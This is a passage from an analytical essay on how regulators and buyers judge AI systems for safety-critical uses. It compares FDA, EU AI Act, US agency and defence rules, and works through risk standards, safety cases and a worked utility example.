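- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. A plan could allow software that finds lung tumours to learn from more scans, but not to start diagnosing heart disease.

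If a manufacturer compares each new version of a device only with the previous one, small losses in performance can add up. Suppose a device finds 90% of tumours when the FDA authorises it, and the plan lets each version find up to one percentage point fewer than the version before. After eight updates, the device could find only 82%, even though every update followed the plan. This risk of gradual decline is one reason to assess the changes together, and comparing each version with the original would prevent it.

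The utility could borrow the idea by agreeing in advance that the vendor can retrain the switching system on new types of switch if each version first makes 3 million simulated decisions without a severe error. The 35-day simulator test would fit between quarterly updates. The vendor would have to apply again if it wanted the system to control a neighbouring network as well.

A change control plan covers changes in the product but not changes in the people who use it. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a slow fall in how many growths doctors find without AI would probably not appear in those reports, because no single missed growth looks like a malfunction. The FDA's most relevant demand on system damage is in its cybersecurity guidance, which asks makers of connected devices to describe how an attack could harm many patients at once. A manufacturer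 could usefully do the same for an ordinary fault in a model that hundreds of hospitals share.

### How a use becomes high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across industries and defines "high-risk" by category, without requiring a risk calculation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

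An AI system can qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first applies to products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices. The AI system must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include assessing people's creditworthiness and serving as a safety component in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity.

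The utility's switching system is therefore high-risk if it counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of that term in July 2026. The definition now excludes systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or automation, with no bearing on safety. But a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. The Commission's guide to *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of software that times a lift's doors, which may be intended only to make the lift run efficiently but could injure someone if it malfunctioned. A switching system that can send current into a line while a crew is holding it should qualify for the same reason, though a vendor might argue that its purpose is to shorten outages.

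Forecasting systems are harder to classify. On its *Critical Infrastructure* page, the Commission puts AI that forecasts energy demand outside the high-risk category because other equipment handles the safety functions. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to harm is indirect, though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability. But AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown is high-risk.

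On this reading, the rules would not cover the forecast that missed the water heaters, even though it could cause a blackout across a district. The Commission's distinction is reasonable where dispatchers have other ways to notice the error, but it works badly once they depend on the forecast, which can happen years after the vendor classified the system.

The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the infrastructure category as a "narrow gateway". However, the European Commission says the examples can be updated. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

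### What the Act demands of a high-risk system

Most duties fall on the provider, which for the utility is the vendor. Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable for each hazard and overall. Before sale, it must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has already set.

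The Act does not specify the thresholds, so a provider has much more freedom than an aircraft maker. But the vendor should not be able to rely on its figure of 99.5% acceptable decisions alone, because that figure averages slow restorations and electrocutions together, and the Act requires a judgement about each hazard.

Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life at an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. This duty covers predictability only loosely. Systems A and B could both declare 99.5% accuracy, and a buyer who read only that figure would not learn that A's errors cluster in storms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the article's provisions on both subjects.

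**Long-term impact.** Providers must collect data on how their systems perform after sale and use it to look for new risks. If a system continues to learn in use, they must also limit feedback loops, in which its biased outputs shape its later inputs. The requirement to limit feedback loops could apply to a switching system that kept learning from faults its own switching had caused. It less clearly applies to a model that the vendor retrains in-house and releases as a new version.

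Some organisations must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. These organisations must describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, whom it could affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. If any of this changes, they must update the assessment.

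A bank would therefore have to consider the people its loan software might harm. A thorough bank might include what happens to borrowers' credit scores after the loan, but the article does not require it to consider how people will adapt to the system. The electricity company would not have to do the assessment, because the duty excludes critical infrastructure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6* states that this includes the supply of electricity.

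**System damage**

The Commission says it treats infrastructure as high-risk partly because a failure could cause "appreciable disruptions in social and economic activities". But the provider's risk assessment only has to cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that better design or information could reasonably reduce. The provider would have to consider a regional blackout because it endangers people, but a day without card payments would be harder to classify as one of those risks.

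Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, and it suggests backups. But it does not require anyone to find out what would happen if 50 utilities used the same model and it failed at all of them at once.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of AI systems for infrastructure assess their own systems without an outside body, though the Commission can change this rule. Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker, and the provider knows its product best. But it also lets the company that profits from the sale judge what risk is acceptable, so a utility buying the system would be wise to ask for the test results instead of relying on the provider's declaration.

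### Updates under the Act, and the new dates

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must assess a high-risk system again after a "substantial modification". Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes this as a change of purpose or a change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

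This resembles the FDA's change control plan, except that a vendor of grid software would assess its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, with an extra year for regulated products. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Aircraft, and now machinery, fall under their own industry's rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

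Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If the vendor sold one switching system in November 2027, it could keep selling identical copies to the other 49 utilities for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030.

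The exemption spares companies from reassessing equipment that has worked well for a long time. But it gives a vendor a reason to keep an old design, even when a redesign would make it safer. A vendor that retrains its model every three months would have to decide each time whether the new version has a significantly different design.

### AI used by American government agencies

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, defines a use as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, access to important services, or critical infrastructure. The memorandum presumes that AI performing safety-critical functions of an electricity grid is high-impact. These rules would apply to a federal power agency but not to a private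 utility.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model can test it by querying it and observing the answers. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system for unexpected effects, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal.

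Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. They are supposed to stop using high-impact systems that do not comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. No outside regulator can refuse approval. The memorandum treats an update as something to monitor and sets no fixed test for when an agency must start again.

The memorandum goes further than the EU's Article 9 on system damage in one respect, because an effect on infrastructure is enough for its rules to apply, even if nobody is hurt. It does not include a method for agencies to estimate that effect.

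### Autonomous weapons and the Minab strike

The memorandum does not apply to national security systems. Weapons are covered by Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

The directive sets strict requirements for predictability. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions. Designers must also reduce both the likelihood and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. This requirement covers part of the system damage criterion. The directive barely covers effects over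 years, such as how commanders' judgement changes once they are used to the weapon.

Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. After a software change, the department must retest the weapon to check that its safety features still work. If changes to the algorithms, targets or environment fundamentally alter the risks, senior officials must review the weapon again.

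These approvals apply to weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Software that suggests targets to people is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, even if those people accept nearly all its suggestions.

That gap matters for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, which killed about 120 children. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on February 28. Maven, an AI targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every minute and a half on average, but many people can examine targets at once, so the pace doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

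AI's role in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.

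These accounts could all be partly true. Software can process an old record exactly as designed, and a person can approve the result because the software presented it. To tell how much the AI contributed, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed, how old the data were, and what people checked before approving the target. Requiring operators to record this information would be useful for any system that only advises, including a forecasting tool in a utility's control room.

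### When the supplier is treated as the risk

A supplier can also choose to change a model after it has been approved. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

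The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the majority's ruling still stood in mid-November.

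The argument applies to other companies too, whatever the courts finally decide about Anthropic. Almost any vendor that can update a model can also restrict it, withdraw it or change how it behaves. Customers need the vendor to have that power so that it can fix dangerous faults, but they have reason to fear it if they and the vendor disagree about how to use the system.

Even if its vendor has opinions, the utility can reduce its exposure by keeping a copy of the approved version on its own computers, testing each update before installing it, and requiring the vendor to give notice before withdrawing the service.

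### How the regimes compare

In the table below, "strong" means the rules require evidence on a criterion before use. "Partial" means they cover only part of the criterion, or mainly require monitoring for problems afterwards, and "weak" means they contain little or nothing specific to it.

Predictability is the only criterion for which every regulatory regime requires evidence before approval. Requirements are weakest for long-term impact, partly because the evidence does not exist until people have used a system for years. Regulators could still require a record of how well staff perform before the system is introduced, and set a date for retesting them.

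Approval requirements cover system damage thoroughly only within a single aircraft or power plant, where one organisation is responsible for the whole design. Other rules usually cover damage that spreads from one organisation to another, if any do. In North America, for example, mandatory reliability standards require operators of the main grid to plan for the loss of lines and generators. Their planning scenarios focus much more on this kind of equipment than on an AI model that 50 utilities share.

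| Regime | Predictability | Long-term impact | System damage | When the model is updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Strong: limits tied to severity, but AI methods still unsettled | Partial: monitoring in service | Strong, within one aircraft | Approval of significant design changes |
| Nuclear power | Strong: safety analysis, with no binding rules specific to AI | Partial: ten-yearly reviews in the UK and Canada | Strong, within one plant | In the US, approval unless the change passes set tests |
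| Medical devices (FDA) | Strong: evidence of performance | Partial: reports of harm, but not of lost skill | Partial: attacks that harm many patients | No new submission if the change follows an authorised plan |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Strong: tests against thresholds the provider sets | Partial: monitoring, feedback loops and some rights assessments | Partial: interaction with other systems | New assessment after a substantial modification |
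| US agencies (M-25-21) | Strong: realistic tests, with waivers possible | Partial: monitoring and reassessment | Partial: infrastructure counts, but no method for assessing damage | Monitoring, with no fixed trigger for a new approval |
| US autonomous weapons (3000.09) | Strong: realistic tests against an adaptive enemy | Weak | Partial: unintended attacks | New tests, and a new senior review if the risks change fundamentally |

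## Weighing the three criteria in one decision

None of these regimes has a general rule for a system that does well on one criterion and badly on another. On the compensatory view, strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. On the threshold view, a system must meet a minimum standard on each criterion, however well it does on the others.

### Offsetting a weakness or passing every test

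The compensatory view usually takes the form of expected cost. The buyer multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the lowest total. This requires an exchange rate between harms. The utility might count one severe and possibly fatal switching error as equal to 1,000 ordinary bad decisions. A system that prevented 65 ordinary bad decisions a year would then be worth having unless it added more than 0.065 severe errors a year, or one in about 15 years.

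The best argument for this view is that rejecting a system also hurts people, because the outages and injuries it would have prevented still happen. Someone following a rule that ignores those harms may knowingly choose the option that hurts more people.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a case that counts against this view. A technician is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing the technician at once would mean interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If enough people are watching, adding up the harms favours leaving the technician there until the match ends, which seems plainly wrong. At the utility's exchange rate, a system could electrocute one worker every year and still be acceptable, as long as it also prevented more than 1,000 slow restorations. A higher exchange rate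 would change the number of restorations needed, but repair crews would still bear the risk for the customers' benefit.

Supporters of thresholds can also point out that expected cost cannot be estimated reliably for a poor system. If nobody can tell when the system will fail or how far the damage could spread, the probabilities are guesses, and a vendor can choose guesses that favour a sale. A minimum standard set in advance is harder to negotiate away.

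But thresholds can produce absurd results near the line. Suppose the utility requires 99.9% of routine decisions to be right, and a system reaches 99.89%. It would make about 20 bad decisions a year, while the dispatchers make 90. Rejecting it would mean about 70 more bad decisions a year over a shortfall of 0.01 percentage points. The dispatchers, at 99.5%, also fail the standard, and the threshold view provides no way to choose when every option fails.

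A mixed rule avoids the worst of both problems. The utility can set a few limits on the most serious harms, apply them to both its current arrangements and the new system, and then compare expected costs among the options that pass.

### When one criterion works against another

If 50 utilities use one standard model, they can pool their experience and learn its error rate much faster, but a single fault could disable all of them at once. The table compares this with five different models, each used by ten utilities. It assumes that each model has a 0.1% yearly chance of a fault that disables every utility using it, that faults in different models are independent, and that the models do not change.

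| | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year for each model | 1 million | 200,000 |
| Time to show fewer than one severe error per million decisions | 3 years | 15 years |
| Yearly chance of a shared fault | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Utilities disabled by one fault | 50 | 10 |

The expected number of utilities disabled is the same in both columns, 0.05 a year. Variety is therefore better on system damage only if losing 50 utilities at once is more than five times as bad as losing ten. It probably is, because 40 working utilities can lend crews and power to the other ten. It is harder to say whether that advantage is worth 12 more years of uncertainty about each model.

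Updates create a similar conflict, because they fix known errors but make earlier test results less relevant. Suppose the vendor finds a fault that causes a severe error once in 100,000 decisions and offers a fix. There is a 1% chance that the fix introduces a worse fault, one that causes a severe error once in 1,000 decisions. The expected rate after the update is

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

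which is no better than before. Now suppose the utility first runs the new version through 3,000 simulated decisions, which takes 50 minutes in the fast simulator. If the simulator can reproduce the new fault, there is a 95% chance that the test will expose it. After a clean run, the expected rate falls to about one in 2 million. A short test can therefore make the update clearly worthwhile, although it says little about faults too rare to appear in 3,000 decisions.

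Predictability can also make the long-term impact worse. The utility can hand storms to its dispatchers only because System A's errors cluster in storms, and that arrangement deprives the dispatchers of routine practice.

### Standards of acceptable risk

Safety engineers have three common standards for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

British law requires organisations to keep risks **as low as reasonably practicable**, which means reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, adds outer limits. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly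 acceptable.

Suppose the switching system just meets its target of one severe error per million decisions. At 20,000 decisions a year, it would make one severe error every 50 years on average. If half of these errors killed one of the utility's 200 repair workers, each worker's risk of death would be 1 in 20,000 a year, which is between the two limits. A further safeguard that halved the risk would prevent 0.005 deaths a year. If the utility valued preventing a death at $10 million, the safeguard would be worth $50,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The British rule would probably still require it, because although the law sets no exact ratio, a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

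One option is to require that a new system be at least as good as what it replaces. French railways have long used a version of this standard, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one. The standard is partly compensatory, because a new train may be worse in one respect if it is better in others. It is easy to explain and relies on the existing system's actual record, but it also allows whatever level of danger people live with now.

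The aviation limits and the utility's target for severe errors are fixed ceilings. A ceiling protects people even where current practice is bad, but someone has to choose the number, often without knowing whether anyone can meet it or prove that they have.

The three standards give different verdicts on the same proposals.

| Standard | System A decides everything | System A takes routine faults, dispatchers take storms and keep in practice |
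|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fails, because a cheap handover would prevent about 35 bad decisions a year | Passes if no further safeguard is worth requiring |
| At least as good as the dispatchers | Passes in total (100 bad decisions against 130), fails in storms (82 against 40) | Passes on ordinary errors |
| Fixed ceiling on severe errors | Unknown | Unknown |

### Whether "better than people" is enough

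A vendor could argue that replacing dispatchers with System A would reduce harm, because dispatchers make 130 bad decisions a year and System A makes 100. The argument is strong if several assumptions hold.

The two figures must measure the same thing. The system's figure comes from the vendor's tests, while the dispatchers' comes from ordinary work, where a harmless mistake may never be recorded. The system's advantage is much larger than it looks if the records miss half of the dispatchers' errors, and smaller if the vendor's tests included too few storms. The utility can check by giving the system and the dispatchers the same simulated faults and having judges score the decisions without knowing who made them.

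The errors must also be about equally harmful. If one in 1,000 of the dispatchers' bad decisions is severe, they make 0.13 severe errors a year. If one in 100 of the system's bad decisions is severe, it makes one severe error a year, nearly eight times as many, even though it makes fewer errors in total.

The vendor's comparison also leaves out other options, such as combining System A with the dispatchers or perhaps training the dispatchers better. If the combination would get only 65 decisions wrong, the fact that System A outperforms the dispatchers is a poor reason to let it decide everything.

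A further objection is that the same model may make the same mistake at 50 utilities on the same afternoon, while a tired dispatcher's mistake is limited to one control room. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because human errors can be shared too. Dispatchers share manuals and training courses, and programmers working separately have written versions of a program that failed on the same inputs. A shared fault is also easier to correct everywhere once someone finds it.

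With the combined arrangement, 50 utilities would avoid 3,250 bad decisions a year. A shared failure with a 0.1% yearly chance would have to be as bad as 3.25 million ordinary bad decisions to cancel that gain. If a typical bad decision leaves 10,000 customers without power for an extra hour, the shared failure would have to black out all 50 million customers for 27 days. If a typical bad decision affects only 1,000 customers, the blackout needed to cancel the gain falls to less than three days, or to six and a half hours if the yearly chance of a shared failure is also 1% instead of 0.1%.

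So the objection alone does not defeat the comparison, but it could under quite ordinary assumptions. Counting customer-hours also understates the harm of a long blackout, and nobody can measure the 0.1% figure in advance.

An AI system also has no career to lose. DeBardeleben stresses this difference while accepting that many AI systems will outperform many people. But the dispatchers' 130 errors already reflect any care that comes from fear of losing a job, so the utility should not credit them for it again when it compares error rates. Accountability matters more in situations that neither record covers, such as an order that would help meet a performance target by hiding a danger.

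### A short safety case for the switching system

Engineers often combine such arguments in a safety case, which must support each claim with evidence and covers a single stated use and setting. Operators of petrochemical plants, for example, must submit one to their regulator (Sujan et al., 2016).

The main claim in the utility's case might be that System A can make routine switching decisions on this network without exceeding the agreed limits on deaths and large blackouts, with dispatchers handling storms and 1,800 routine decisions a year. Four smaller claims support it.

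| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad routine decisions are rare | The system gets 99.9% of them right | Test results on routine faults | It may do worse on new types of switch |
| It will not send power into a line with a crew on it more than once in a million decisions | The system and the interlock would both have to fail | 30,000 clean simulated decisions, and a proof that leaves 1% doubt about the interlock | A crew may forget to register |
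| It cannot start a large blackout | It can operate only three switches before a dispatcher must confirm the next step | Simulations of all 20.8 million possible changes, in 20 situations | The load may rise after the check, as it did with the water heaters |
| Dispatchers can still take over | They keep practising | Fewer than 18 errors in 600 simulated storm decisions each year | Nobody has seen the control room without its most experienced staff |

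The last column is the most useful part for the person who has to approve the system, because it turns a general worry about AI into specific questions. Some of these have simple answers. For example, the utility could require a crew to register before collecting its tools.

If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the table's four claims, and the doubts are independent, the assessor can be only 81% confident that all four are true. The table leaves out the danger that 49 other utilities might use the same model, because no evidence from one network can settle it.

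### The Nimrod and paper safety

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. The best-known example is the British military's safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), written for the British government, investigated the causes.

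The Nimrod's safety case had been finished only the year before the accident. In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and lost the best chance of preventing the accident.

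A vendor could make the same mistake with System A. A vendor who already believes the system is safer than people will tend to treat each test as confirmation, and could take the 99.5% average as evidence of safety, as happened with the 30 years of flying, though neither figure is much evidence against one rare and deadly fault.

In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017, in *Zen and safety cases*) listed wider faults in military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, audits that checked only the process, and too little input from the equipment's operators. Haddon-Cave called the result a culture of "paper safety". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a similar "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

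The Nimrod Review recommended calling the documents "Risk Cases", which would at least change the question an author starts with. Haddon-Cave said in a speech to the oil and gas industry's *Piper 25* conference that the government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations.

Independent challenge is the most obvious remedy, but giving someone a formally independent role is not enough. QinetiQ had such a role in the Nimrod safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote with a Ministry of Defence team. The challenger needs access to the system and its test data, time to use them, and the power to stop approval. It also helps if the challenger's job is to show how the system could kill someone, since a reviewer who only checks that the documents are complete may never look for this.

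The utility could test its reviewers by planting ten mistakes in the safety case. If they found six of those and three real mistakes, it could estimate that there were five real mistakes in total, two of them still undiscovered. This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, so the estimate is probably too low.

The Nimrod does not prove that safety cases do more harm than good. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a response to a critique by one of the developers of STPA, objects that the critique gave this one failure too much weight compared with research on the benefits. Wilkinson agrees that rigorous evidence is lacking. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to show that a document prevented one that did not happen. Sujan and colleagues also cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool, and Habli and colleagues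 (2020), in *Safety Cases*, subtitled their review of the problem *An Impending Crisis?*

### Safety cases and outside checks for AI

Researchers have nevertheless begun adapting safety cases to AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by researchers at the University of York and elsewhere, extends them to whole systems that contain AI, from narrow tools to general-purpose models. In its approach, a safety case covers fairness and privacy alongside physical safety and makes any trade-offs between them explicit. This would suit a hospital or a bank, but someone must still decide which trade-offs are acceptable.

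*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined how sure a decision-maker should be of a safety case's main claim. Its example was an argument that a model is not capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks. The researchers found it hard to put a number on their confidence, but trying to do so improved the case. The 95% figures in the utility's example should likewise be treated as a way to find weak points.

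Outside assessors can examine how an organisation built a system as well as how it performs. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow accounting's distinction between audit and assurance. They describe an audit as mainly checking results after deployment and looking for failures to comply. Assurance also examines the process behind the results, continues throughout the system's life, and aims to improve it. They define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system.

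Their assessors use a chart of who is responsible for what, a set of interview questions for each group, a rubric of good practice, and a template for the final report. The groups include end users and the communities a system affects, so the interviews would help supply the operators' views that Haddon-Cave complained were missing. At the utility, the assessors would talk to dispatchers and repair crews as well as the vendor's engineers.

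The researchers tried the method on a large company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. But they applied the method themselves, and neither tool could cause damage such as a blackout. They did not try to show that a better process leads to better outcomes. A rubric is also easy to fill in without much thought, so assessors of high-risk systems could go back to ticking boxes.

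### Who decides how much risk to accept

A utility can decide what it will pay for a safeguard, but it has a weaker claim to decide what danger its workers and customers should accept. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that such decisions must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research.

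The report, published on November 18, concerns the most capable general-purpose models. It identifies ten gaps in British rules and recommends measures to close each one. The first gap is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds, and another is the absence of "safety-proof evidence before release". The committee also wants developers' safety claims to be independently verified, and it wants powers to restrict or halt deployment.

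The UK's AI Security Institute currently relies on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models. The committee points out that this does not guarantee access before release, or that any action will follow if the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, as one of five approaches that would work together.

The demand for thresholds fits the threshold view, though the committee also wants to maximise AI's benefits, and someone still has to put a number on each threshold. The term "safety-proof" is misleading if it suggests that tests can prove a general-purpose model safe. It would be more realistic to require evidence that the risk is below a stated limit.

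On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles for AI, according to a transcript that the committee's chair posted (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They are human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. The experts who do the verification might work inside the AI companies, which would improve their access but could make it harder for them to stay independent. None of the four principles sets an acceptable level of risk.

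### The utility's decision

The utility can now compare its options, with the dispatchers' possible loss of skill included.

| Option | Bad decisions a year | Compensatory view | Threshold view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers decide everything | 130 | Worst at first | Unknown, because nobody has measured their severe errors |
| System A decides everything | 100 | Better | Fails, with 4.1% of storm decisions wrong and nobody left in practice |
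| Handover without practice | 58, perhaps rising to 118 | Best at first, but risky | Fails unless the dispatchers are shown to keep their skill |
| Handover with practice | 65 | Best until the utility knows whether skill will last | Passes if severe errors stay below the ceiling |

On both views, the handover with practice is the better choice, at least for the first year, and the utility should test the system before it operates any switches. Running 3 million simulated decisions takes 35 days, and the delay leads to about six extra bad decisions. The utility can then introduce the system in stages, with the interlock, the three-switch limit and separate districts in place.

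The views differ if the tests suggest that System A makes severe errors slightly too often. In this arrangement, it makes 16,200 decisions a year and prevents 65 bad ones. If a severe error counts as 1,000 ordinary ones, the benefit outweighs the harm if the system's severe-error rate exceeds the dispatchers' by less than about four per million decisions. Suppose the dispatchers' rate is one per million.

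| System A's severe errors per million decisions | Compensatory view | Threshold view |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Approve | Approve |
| 1 to 5 | Approve | Reject |
| Above 5 | Reject | Reject |

If the utility counted a severe error as 10,000 ordinary ones, the middle range would shrink to between 1 and 1.4. The more weight it gives to a death, the less the two views differ in this case.

At two severe errors per million, the utility should reject the system because it would double the danger to repair crews in exchange for shorter outages. But the dispatchers' rate of one per million is an assumption. If their true rate is three per million, rejecting the system would leave the crews in more danger than adopting it, and the utility should relax its ceiling while it looks for further safeguards.

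The most important unknown is therefore how System A's rate of severe errors compares with the dispatchers'. The utility's own records are too few to establish the dispatchers' rate, because even ten years without a severe error would rule out only rates above 15 per million decisions. The 50 utilities together have records of 10 million decisions over the same period. If those records contained 30 severe errors, the dispatchers' rate would be about three per million, with a plausible range of two to four.
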